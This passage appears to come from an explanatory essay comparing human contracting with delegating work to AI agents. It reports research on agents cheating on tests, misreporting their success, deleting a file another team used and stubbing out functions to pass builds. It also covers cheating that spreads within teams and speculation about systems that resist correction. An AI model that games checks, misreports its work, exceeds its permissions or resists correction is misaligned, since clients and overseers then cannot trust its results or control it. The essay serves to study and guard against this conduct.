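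The client should decide whether a substitute is acceptable. An AI agent that replaces the software library named in the brief with an equally good one is like a builder who installs a different brand of pipe from the one specified. The client may have chosen the original library for its licence, and the agent can't tell that from the code.

### Two disputed software projects

Both standards compare the work with what the contract required, but the parties to a large project may no longer agree on what the contract required. The car-rental company Hertz hired the consulting firm Accenture in 2016 to rebuild its website and mobile apps. According to John Belden of the advisory firm UpperEdge, Hertz first paid $7 million for a blueprint, and the companies signed a letter of intent for the next phase in January 2017. Hertz ended the work in May 2018 and sued Accenture in 2019.

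Hertz alleged that it had paid Accenture more than $32 million without getting a usable website or app, and had spent over $10 million more on completing the project, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Hertz sues Accenture for failure to deliver and 'seriously deficient' work*. It also complained about a tablet page layout and an interactive style guide, both of which it considered part of the deal, and accused Accenture of demanding extra money to complete work, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Hertz fires back stating Accenture's motion to dismiss 'has no merit'*. If the contract included the tablet layout, leaving it out was a defect; otherwise, asking for it was a change that Accenture could charge for.

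According to Belden's summary, Accenture replied that Hertz was responsible for user acceptance testing, for connecting the site to its other systems and for all the content, without which the site could not launch. Accenture also planned to claim the invoice payments that Hertz had withheld over alleged defects. In October 2019, Judge Pauley dismissed part of the case and let part continue (*Hertz Corporation v. Accenture LLP*, 2019). At that stage a judge has to presume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order contains no finding on the quality of Accenture's work.

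A similar case in England did go to judgment. Rolls-Royce hired a German firm, Topalsson, to build a tool that shows customers realistic pictures of the car they are configuring. The parties revised the timetable after signing, and the court held that the revised dates were binding, according to RPC's *Terminating software agreements when they fail to deliver software deliverables on time* (2023). The contract listed "Technical Go-Live" as a milestone but didn't define it, so the judge had to decide what it meant, as Bristows' *Make sure your drafting is tip-“Topalsson”* explains.

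Rolls-Royce's first notice of termination was invalid, according to Stephenson Harwood's *We are never ever getting back together*. Bevan Brittan's *High Court awards substantial damages to customer in IT contract* notes that the second notice, which referred to the March version of the plan, was effective. A client who rejects work after several changes should therefore check that the rejection cites the current terms.

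### New tests for the second currency

When the couple with the garage added a window, they also extended the opening-and-locking test to cover it. Every change to an AI agent's task needs a matching change to its tests, because the agent will work towards whatever tests remain in the brief.

The rewritten invoice brief was meant to do this, but an agent could meet its criteria and still leave all 300 currencies blank. The criteria require every record to match the old one "apart from currencies added from the payment records", which doesn't require the agent to add any. A more careful version could look like this.

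| Original criterion | Problem after the change | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Every record in the new database matches the old one | A correctly labelled invoice no longer matches | All fields match, except that each of the 300 has the currency in its payment record, or stays blank and appears on a list if it has no payment record |
| The existing tests pass | Some of them require a single currency | The same tests pass, except those that the client has removed by name |
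| The test invoices come out the same from both databases | The old service can't produce invoices in euros | Dollar invoices come out the same; euro invoices match ten samples that an accountant has worked out by hand |
| None | A monthly report could add dollars to euros | Every total is in one currency |

Naming the tests to remove matters because an agent told to drop "tests that no longer apply" may also drop one it can't get to pass. The last row is new because totals can't mix currencies when there is only one. The client can look for such gaps by asking what a lazy or careless agent could deliver that would still pass.

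### Delegating only what somebody can check

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "contract-first decomposition" for their rule of dividing work until somebody can check each part. They list four ways to check a result. The client can inspect it, or a third party can audit it. The worker can supply a cryptographic proof that an agreed program ran correctly on the agreed data, or several agents can judge the result separately, with payment for those who agree with the majority. The last method is risky if all the agents use the same model, since they may make the same mistake and be paid for it.

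In the invoice example, a program can check the copied records, and an accountant can check the euro invoices. But no record shows the currency of the 12 unpaid invoices, so neither the client nor another agent could check a currency label on them. Under the rule, the agent may list them and draft a question to each customer, but it should not choose a currency.

A service can fail even if each part passes its own test. The database and the code may each pass alone but be too slow together at the end of the month, so the client needs a final test of the complete service. For some work, checking the parts separately also misses the purpose of the whole. An agent could meet every requirement for a consultant's report, such as length, sources and arithmetic, and still produce one that doesn't help anyone make a decision.

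### Payment on proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces the client's approval with a mathematical proof. The client and the contractor write their agreement in a formal language, specifying a goal, a deadline and clauses that must hold at all times. A program called the Airlock holds the payment and controls the agent's tools. The agent must attach a proof to each action, and the Airlock checks the proof before allowing the action.

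In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Bookings may total at most €2,000, every hotel needs a rating of at least 7, and the passport may go only to the consulate. Before an action with input i can run in state s, the agent must prove that

for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

where D(i, s, s′) means that the action could lead to s′, according to an agreed description of the tool, and C(s′) means that all the clauses hold there. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove this for a booking of at most €1,100 including fees, but not for one of €1,200. It can't see everything, so its proof must cover every state that fits what it can see.

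The agency's €300 fee is handled the same way. The agent collects the fee by proving that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the visa has been granted. The family doesn't have to approve the payment and can't block it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. A silent client therefore no longer delays the payment, which is the problem deemed acceptance was meant to solve.

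No formula can define a nice hotel, so the parties agree beforehand on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its rating as true. The system records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. A hotel could still write its description to get a higher rating.

A proof also can't fix a wrong specification. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could prove that it had met every term and collect its fee for a useless trip. Similarly, if the invoice client's goal were "every invoice has a currency", an agent could label all 300 invoices in dollars, whatever their actual currency, and still produce a valid proof.

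Machine-checked proofs in the language Lean support the theory, but nobody has yet measured whether agents can complete useful jobs this way at an acceptable cost. Language models have become good at finding formal proofs, so writing the right agreement will probably be the harder part. Payments and bookings are easier to describe formally than a change to an old invoice program.

### How often agents cheat on tests

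A contractor can pass an acceptance test without doing the work, for example by levelling only the part of the floor where the inspector always measures. In AI research, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan measured this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

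| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives the Claude and Grok figures. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or defeat the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space, but deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

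The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but even a low rate of cheating adds up. If an agent cheated in 4.1% of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks would be 57%; at 0.8%, it would be 15%. These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary work, where an agent may have less opportunity to cheat than in scenarios written to test for it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

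Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute used another model to search its evaluation records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

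### What an accepted cheat does to the next agent

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, and allowed agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

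Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained, and a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

The 44% is high because these agents had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid tested the effect of that sentence separately, and 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading it. Among team agents with an empty record who didn't read it, 4 of 68 cheated. A client who writes "the work is accepted when the tests pass" may encourage cheating in much the same way.

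Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task contained a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. So 94% is a poor estimate for any particular team of agents. But the effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model Vaid tested, and in two open models.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents may have been both copying a method that worked and following what the team seemed to allow.

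For staged work, it may help to start each stage with a new agent. When the same agents went on to a new problem, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, while 32% of those that hadn't seen one cheated. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Hidden tests and an independent inspector

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Hidden tests are fair as long as the contractor knows the acceptance criteria. A builder who knows how level the floor must be doesn't need to know where the inspector will measure it. Similarly, the invoice client can publish the rule for euro invoices and keep the ten samples where the agent can't read them.

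Each failed test reveals something about the hidden samples, especially if the client sends the agent a detailed rejection. The client should still explain the fault fully, but use new samples for the retest. The brief should also let the agent report that a test is wrong without counting the report as a failure. Otherwise, an agent given a faulty test can finish only by cheating.

The inspector should be independent of the agent that did the work. Schmalbach's written contracts led agents to supply fuller evidence, but an inspector still has to check that evidence. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat even though it was the same model as the agents that cheated. A separate reviewer therefore seems valuable even if it is the same model, at least when the cheat is visible in the code. A different model or a person is safer for catching misunderstandings that two copies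 of one model might share.

After the agent has finished, the invoice client could personally check a random 50 of the 288 labelled invoices against the payment records. At one minute per invoice and $60 an hour for the client's time, this costs $50. If the agent had mislabelled 15 of the 288, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. If 15 errors would cost the client $1,000, the check is worth doing when the probability of that many errors is above about 5%.

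The client should also keep the old database until the new service has run through a month-end, when it produces its first real totals in two currencies. This partly serves as a warranty, because a fault that the tests missed may show up while the client can still compare the two databases.

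## Who is liable when delegated work goes wrong

Some faults will surface only after the client has accepted the work and switched off the old service. Contracts between people usually specify in advance who will pay for the damage.

### How contracts divide a loss

If the dentist's $60,000 booking website loses a day's appointments, the usual terms require the contractor to repair the fault under the 90-day warranty, but the repair doesn't replace the income the dentist lost that day.

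An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, usually from an outsider's claim. If the contractor copied photographs for the dentist's site without permission and the photographer sues the dentist, the indemnity requires the contractor to pay for the dentist's defence and any award.

Some contracts fix damages in advance, so nobody has to prove a loss. At $200 a day, a contractor who delivers a site 15 days late owes $3,000, whether the dentist lost more or less. US courts generally enforce these "liquidated damages" if the rate was a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty.

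A cap limits the contractor's total liability, often to the contract price, and many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profit. If a fault forces the dentist to spend $5,000 re-entering records and also causes $80,000 in lost business, the dentist might recover only the $5,000.

Insurance and bonds help when the contractor can't pay. Professional liability insurance covers claims that the contractor did careless work. Under a performance bond, a company called the surety promises to get the job finished or pay the client if the contractor defaults. The surety can then recover its money from the contractor, so the bond protects only the client.

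Contractors also try to pass their obligations down to subcontractors. If the website contractor accepts liability of up to $60,000 but its hosting company accepts only up to $2,000, the contractor could have to cover $58,000 itself for a fault that the hosting company caused.

### When the client's design is at fault

In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a contractor named Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans specified where and how to rebuild it. Spearin followed the plans, and the government accepted the new section. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the sewer and flooded the excavation because a dam was blocking a connecting sewer. Neither side had known about the dam, but the government knew that the sewers sometimes overflowed and hadn't told Spearin.

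Repairing the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility, and after 15 months of argument the government cancelled the contract. The Court upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered about $81,000 that Spearin had spent beyond the government's payments, plus $60,000 in lost profit.

Normally, a contractor who agrees to a fixed price bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties. But the Court held that a contractor who must follow the client's plans is not responsible for defects in them. The government had implicitly warranted that the sewer would be adequate by prescribing its size, materials and position. General clauses requiring the contractor to inspect the site and check the plans did not cancel that warranty. US courts still apply the rule, and Syfert's *United States v. Spearin* lists a 2025 federal appeals decision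 that quotes it.

The Court added that Spearin might have borne the risk if the contract hadn't prescribed the new sewer. A client who specifies only a result therefore leaves more of the risk with the contractor.

A change order can shift that risk partway through a job. If the couple with the garage signs a change order for a particular beam above the second window, and the beam is too weak, the builder who installed it correctly has a good defence. The builder is still liable for an uneven floor laid the week before, because a change order normally doesn't affect existing liability. The exception is a release, a clause in which one side gives up claims. A builder who accepts $2,400 "in full settlement of all claims to date" may lose an unrelated claim for an earlier delay. A surety may also escape liability under a bond if the parties substantially alter the job without its consent, so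 many bonds state that the surety doesn't need to be notified of changes.

### Why the brief can't contain these terms

A client could copy all these clauses into an AI agent's brief, but they would have no effect, since the agent has no money of its own and any deposit it posts belongs to someone else. The agent can't appear in court either, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*.

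The *Spearin* rule is also no use in an AI agent's brief, because it protects a contractor from claims and nobody can bring a claim against the agent.

A human agent owes loyalty and care to the person they act for, and courts can enforce those duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the organisation that deploys it.

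Software limits can replace some of the legal control over agents. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering constrains AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. For example, an AI agent without access to the mail system can't email customers, whereas a contractor could break a promise not to email them. But access controls only help prevent losses and don't compensate anyone when losses occur.

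### Instrument or agent

Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, considers an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not the legal agent of either, according to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and software is not a person, however independently it operates.

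DeMott accepts that one part of agency law, the doctrine of apparent authority, may still be useful. Under this doctrine, a company that leads outsiders to believe somebody can act for it may be bound by what that person does. The same could hold for a company that presents an AI agent as its representative. Mik doubts that the doctrine is needed, because the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. Customers may not see the software as separate from the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website and held the airline responsible for its wrong advice about fares.

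Treating AI agents as legal agents could have awkward results, because the law often presumes that a person knows what their agent knows. In the invoice example, the client might be presumed to know about the 300 blank currencies from 23:40 on Friday, before reading the notice.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes the strongest case for using agency law. Gervais and Nay accept that AI systems are not persons, but would treat them as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to the people and companies behind them. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay argue that "the AI went too far" is a poor excuse, and that a company that gives an agent more freedom should bear more of the risk, as it would with an employee.

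They also ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, in which the AI agents invented budget limits without being told to. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible for what its negotiating agent tells people. But it doesn't answer DeMott's objection about consent and legal capacity, because an agent doesn't acquire either by negotiating well.

The same party is often the defendant whether an AI agent is treated as an employee or as a tool, but what an injured outsider has to prove can differ. An employer is liable for an employee's careless act at work even if the employer was careful. If that rule covered AI agents, a client who had set sensible limits could still have to pay for an agent's mistake. If the agent is a tool, the outsider would usually have to show that the user was careless or the product was defective. Under either view, the client has no claim against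 the agent itself.

Making AI agents legal persons wouldn't solve that problem either. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through people whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person acting for it.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

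US law on electronic transactions has avoided much of this debate. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms or knew about the deal.

The model law treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it, so whatever the agent sends counts as that person's act. Its drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

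The model law protects people who make mistakes more than businesses whose software makes them. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated ordering site that offers no chance to correct the error, the customer can undo the order by reporting the mistake promptly and returning the goods, as long as they haven't benefited from them. If a company's AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, the company has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake, which offers less protection. The model law also doesn't determine whether the company can recover its loss from the agent's vendor.

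### What vendors accept

Liability depends mostly on the vendor contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, including purchases. The terms also require users to provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make users responsible for all actions taken on their behalf.

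Business customers get somewhat more protection, but little of it covers bad work. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its service and outputs "as is", with no promise that they are accurate or complete. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the output. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that authorised use infringed intellectual property, with several exceptions. OpenAI's indemnity for output has a similar scope and excludes features still in testing.

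The vendor's indemnity may cover an agent's code that infringes a copyright, but not code that sends bills in the wrong currency. For that, the customer would need another legal ground for a claim. Even then, Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the invoice client had spent $515 in that time, the cap would be $515. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated and apparently older agreement, also set the cap at 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence.

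These terms bind only the vendor and its customer. An outsider harmed by an agent can still try to sue the developer. Gervais and Nay report that courts, which used to treat software mainly as information or a service, have begun to examine AI systems as designed products. This change is unlikely to help someone whose only harm is a wrong bill, since US product liability law mostly covers injury and property damage.

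### Adding an integrator

Larger companies often hire an integrator, a firm that sets up AI agents and connects them to the company's systems. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company has one contract with the integrator and separate contracts with AI vendors.

The law firm's main principle is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. If the company insists on a vendor that the integrator advised against, the integrator will want relief when that vendor's model fails. If the integrator chose the model and set the agent's permissions, it should answer for failures that reasonable design or monitoring would have prevented. If the integrator blames the company for a missed target, for example because the company provided data access late, the integrator should have to report the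 problem promptly, continue any unaffected work, and show that the problem caused it to miss the target.

Gervais and Nay propose a similar division. Developers would be responsible for how they design and train a model, deployers for safeguards and access, integrators for how they fit the agent into a company's work, and users for how far they rely on it. Under current vendor terms, by contrast, the developer accepts little of the loss when the model misbehaves, despite having the most control over its behaviour.

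Integrators usually base their liability caps on their fees, with higher "super caps" for certain losses. Mayer Brown warns that the fees may be small compared with the damage that fast-acting agents can do. It also recommends that the contract cover claims over an agent's actions separately, because indemnities from AI vendors are narrow. Suppose an integrator accepts liability of up to $100,000 and can recover at most $5,000 from the vendor. It then has to insure the other $95,000, include the risk in its price or leave the risk uncovered.

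### Proposals to make developers liable

Congress has not changed this division. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but as of December 4, 2026, it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Mark Warner introduced an AI AGENT Act this year, described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the bill's full title refers to access and data transfer, not compensation.

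The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume that an AI system's operator or maker had caused certain harms, unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal.

### Wrong invoices after a changed instruction

In the invoice example, 12 unpaid invoices have no payment record, so the brief tells the agent to leave their currency blank and list them. Suppose the client gets impatient and writes, "Use euros for any customer in Europe." Seven of the 12 customers are in Europe, and the agent labels their invoices in euros. At the end of the month, the new service sends all seven a reminder, but five had agreed to pay in dollars. Some pay too much, others complain, and fixing the mistake costs the client $1,000 in staff time, bank charges and goodwill credits.

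The client has to put things right with its customers whatever the records contain, because the invoices are its own. It also has no real claim against the vendor. The agent did what the client asked, so even a law on unintended actions would probably not apply.

The outcome could differ if the client had hired an integrator to run the agent. Suppose their contract follows Mayer Brown's principle and caps the integrator's liability at $2,000.

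| What the record contains | Who probably bears the $1,000 |
|---|---|
| A notice that nobody knows the 12 currencies, followed by the client's written order to go by country | The client |
| A request for "euros as well", after which the integrator set the agent to guess by country | The integrator |
| The client's order to go by country, and a log showing that the integrator had already seen the five dollar contracts and said nothing | Disputed, with a good chance that the integrator pays |
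| Only the finished code and the wrong invoices | The client, unless it can prove that the integrator was at fault |

The case in the first row resembles *Spearin*, because the client is liable for a rule it prescribed. The integrator in the third row would struggle to use the same defence, because the doctrine protects contractors who were misled by the plans, not those who noticed the error and kept quiet.

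The first and third rows differ mainly in who knew what before the client gave the order, so the record needs reliable timestamps as well as the exact messages. Mayer Brown advises companies to secure access to agents' logs, tool use, instructions and model versions, and to keep that access for a period after the contract ends. The later access is useful because a customer might not question a reminder for months.

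The record should also show who suggested the rule. Mayer Brown notes that integrators prefer to describe their choices of tools as recommendations that the client accepted, and they could do the same with instructions. If the integrator's agent drafted "use euros for customers in Europe" and the client approved it along with 20 other lines, the final brief would look the same as if the client had written the rule, but the earlier drafts would show that it came from the integrator's agent.

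## What a contract assumes about its parties

An integrator that loses the dispute over the wrong invoices has to pay $1,000 and may lose the client's next job. Contract terms work partly because the parties want to avoid such losses, and an AI agent faces no comparable loss. Contract procedures rest on at least five assumptions about the parties, and few of them hold for a client's own AI agent.

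| Assumption | The couple and their builder | A client and its AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interests | The builder wants a profit, and the couple wants a cheap study | The agent earns nothing, though training may have given it unwanted habits |
| Power to refuse | The builder can turn down a second storey | The agent accepts almost any ordinary request |
| Reputation | An unfair builder loses referrals | The vendor may lose customers, but the agent loses nothing |
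| Shared norms | Nobody has to write "don't damage the neighbours' wall" | The model knows many such norms but doesn't always follow them |
| Courts | A judge can supply a reasonable finishing date | The agent or the client has to fill the gap |

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. In practice, reward functions have gaps, as contracts do, and don't score every action correctly in every situation. OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The program learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

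Most gaps in reward functions have the same causes as gaps in contracts, such as unforeseen events. Others are deliberate, because designers plan to revise a reward once they see its effects, much as a client who buys work in stages settles the details later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

Human contracts mostly work despite their gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, whereas a robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things would ignore it. The worker avoids the vase because the contract has an implied term against breaking things. Someone who broke it could lose money or the job, and most people would also feel guilty. Implied terms protect the worker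 too, since a client can't lock the room and still insist that the worker move the boxes.

Adding "never break a vase" to the reward wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, the worker should probably accept a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would harm them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to predict which actions the community would condemn in a given situation, and to treat that condemnation as negative reward.

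Language models have improved greatly in the first ability since 2018. The second is less reliable, judging by Anthropic's reports of Claude working around restrictions. A client can probably leave the most obvious norms, such as not publishing customers' addresses, out of a brief. It should still write down any limit that a sensible engineer might cross, such as a ban on altering the old database.

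### Weakly and strongly strategic systems

A contractor has interests before anybody writes a contract, while an AI system gets its goal from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the two sides still conflict as soon as the reward differs from what people want, even though in principle they shouldn't. The system can then score well at people's expense. They call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system could also resist correction, for example by manipulating people or rewriting its own reward.

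"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies two results from economics to weakly strategic AI systems. The first concerns jobs that are only partly measurable. Paying teachers by test scores encourages test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Designers of AI systems should likewise sometimes reward measurable success less than they could. The second result is that if the decisions that matter most to a business are ones the contract doesn't specify, the best solution may be to sell the contractor the business. The equivalent for an AI system is a reward that includes more of what the owner cares about. For example, the designers of a program that labels photographs could also score it on lost users and bad publicity.

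A contractor who would lose by a change to the task usually wants payment for agreeing to it, and the old contract affects how much. A strongly strategic system might similarly resist a new goal unless its designers made the change worthwhile under the old goal. It might also withhold information that people would need to overrule it. One possible remedy is to design the system to treat its goal as an estimate, which would make corrections useful to it.

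Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this part of their analysis as speculative. The failures that follow changes in SWE-Shift look more like missed checks and outdated information than resistance to a new goal, so the invoice client has more reason to worry about a weakly strategic agent.

### Prompts as contracts

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) extends the argument to language models. It defines a contract as a pair (a, r), where a is the model's action and r(x, y) is the reward for answering prompt x with output y. A user who writes a prompt implicitly proposes a contract, and the model implicitly accepts or rejects it. Rejection means the model doesn't converge on the desired output.

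This definition stretches the idea of consent rather far, because it counts a model that can't do a task as having rejected the contract. A builder who tries and fails to lay a level floor hasn't rejected the contract. The definition also merges two separate events, since the reward shapes the model during training, while most users write their prompts afterwards and don't reward it.

Stanczak and colleagues propose filling the gaps in these contracts as societies do, with social norms, economic methods for weighing conflicting preferences, and rules that either outsiders or the model itself can apply. They also see the gaps as an opportunity for the people affected to help decide what a model should do. They deliberately leave out the technical details, so the paper offers research directions but no tested method.

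### No fee to protect

An AI agent keeps none of the client's money, so bargaining with it over the $110 quote for a second currency is pointless. The agent may well agree to do the work for $80, but the vendor will still bill for whatever the work uses, and the client will only have a worse forecast.

Discussing costs can still be useful. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes a limit, which stops a program, from a budget, which an agent can weigh against the value of its goal. An agent with a budget can tell the client what another $30 would buy, or what to leave out to save $30.

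But an agent with no fee may still have a bias, because training can reward it for appearing finished. Developers often ask people to compare two answers and then fit a reward model to their choices. In the standard version, which Stanczak and colleagues describe, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose one report on the invoice move admits that 12 currencies are missing and another leaves this out. If three out of four people prefer the second report because it looks complete, the fitted reward for it is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training on that reward would favour reports that hide gaps.

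Besides the agents that cheat on acceptance tests, there is some evidence of this habit in real work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into Rust. When Sumner asked for every package to compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner thinks an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, much as a human author is.

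This is one engineer's impression, and there may be a simpler explanation. Empty functions do compile, so the agents may have written the stand-ins only because they took the request literally. Either way, the problem stopped within hours after Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The time a client would spend haggling with a contractor is better spent on inspections like this.

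### What an agent's agreement is worth

A builder who signs a change order has considered the price and prefers doing the work to refusing it, but an AI agent's agreement is much weaker evidence of such a judgment. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that a worker carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, they write, the zone covers almost anything that the safety training and system instructions don't forbid. For example, a request to add a second currency breaks no such rule, so an agent may accept it whether or not it makes sense. If the request passes through several agents, a mistake in it can reach the last one without being questioned.

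When an agent does refuse, it is often because of the vendor's rules, which are unrelated to whether the work fits under the cap.

An agent's questions may be better evidence of its goals than its agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a strongly strategic system's willingness to seek human input might show how closely its goals match the client's. They borrow the idea from Michael Spence's theory of education, in which a degree signals ability because able people find it easier to earn. Similarly, a system loses little by handing over a decision if it would have made the same choice as the client. Counting the questions isn't enough to judge alignment, since a badly aligned system could ask about trivia and decide the important matters itself. The idea is untested, but a client can reasonably be more reassured by one question about the 300 blank currencies than by ten about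 date formats.

A second agent can supply some of the missing resistance. In Sumner's project, at least two reviewing agents saw each change without the author's reasoning and had to assume that the code was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. A client could likewise ask a separate agent to argue against a proposed change. Such an agent will nearly always find some objection, so the client still has to judge whether the objection matters.

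### When starting again is cheaper

Change procedures assume that finished work is expensive to replace. Two large rewrites in 2026 suggest this is becoming less true of software. Agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have done it. The rewrite of the program that runs GitHub's Copilot agent produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), GitHub's own account, describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

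Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, whereas the choice of language used to lock a project in. If so, the hold-up problem shrinks as well, because a client who can cheaply replace a contractor's code has little reason to pay a high price for a change to it. Giving a new agent a clean brief may also be easier than amending the old one.

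Both projects had an advantage, though, because the old program already defined the right result, and Bun's tests made more than a million checks that worked on either version. This is much closer to a complete contract than most clients get. A client who asks for a second currency, for example, has no old two-currency service to compare with the new one. Even with that advantage, Anthropic reports that 19 faults surfaced after the team adopted the new version of Bun, and that the team has fixed them all.

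Human review also brings back much of the cost. At their peak, Bun's agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person who reads 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute's output. GitHub's engineers merged their rewrite in 128 batches with human review, an average of over 6,000 lines per batch. Reading all 800,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours, or $120,000 at the invoice client's rate of $60 an hour. Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. A full reading would have doubled that bill. The reviewers may have read much less, in which case they relied more on the tests.

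In the invoice example, the forecast was $515 for selective repair and $730 for a restart, a difference of $215. If agent work became ten times cheaper, the difference would be $21.50, or about 21 minutes of the client's time. A restart would then be better if the client needed longer than that to work out what to keep. But if the client had already spent $50 checking the copied invoices by hand, a restart would waste that check, and repair would usually be better again. With either option, customers would still have received the email saying their invoices would stay in dollars.

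### Directing an agent like an employee

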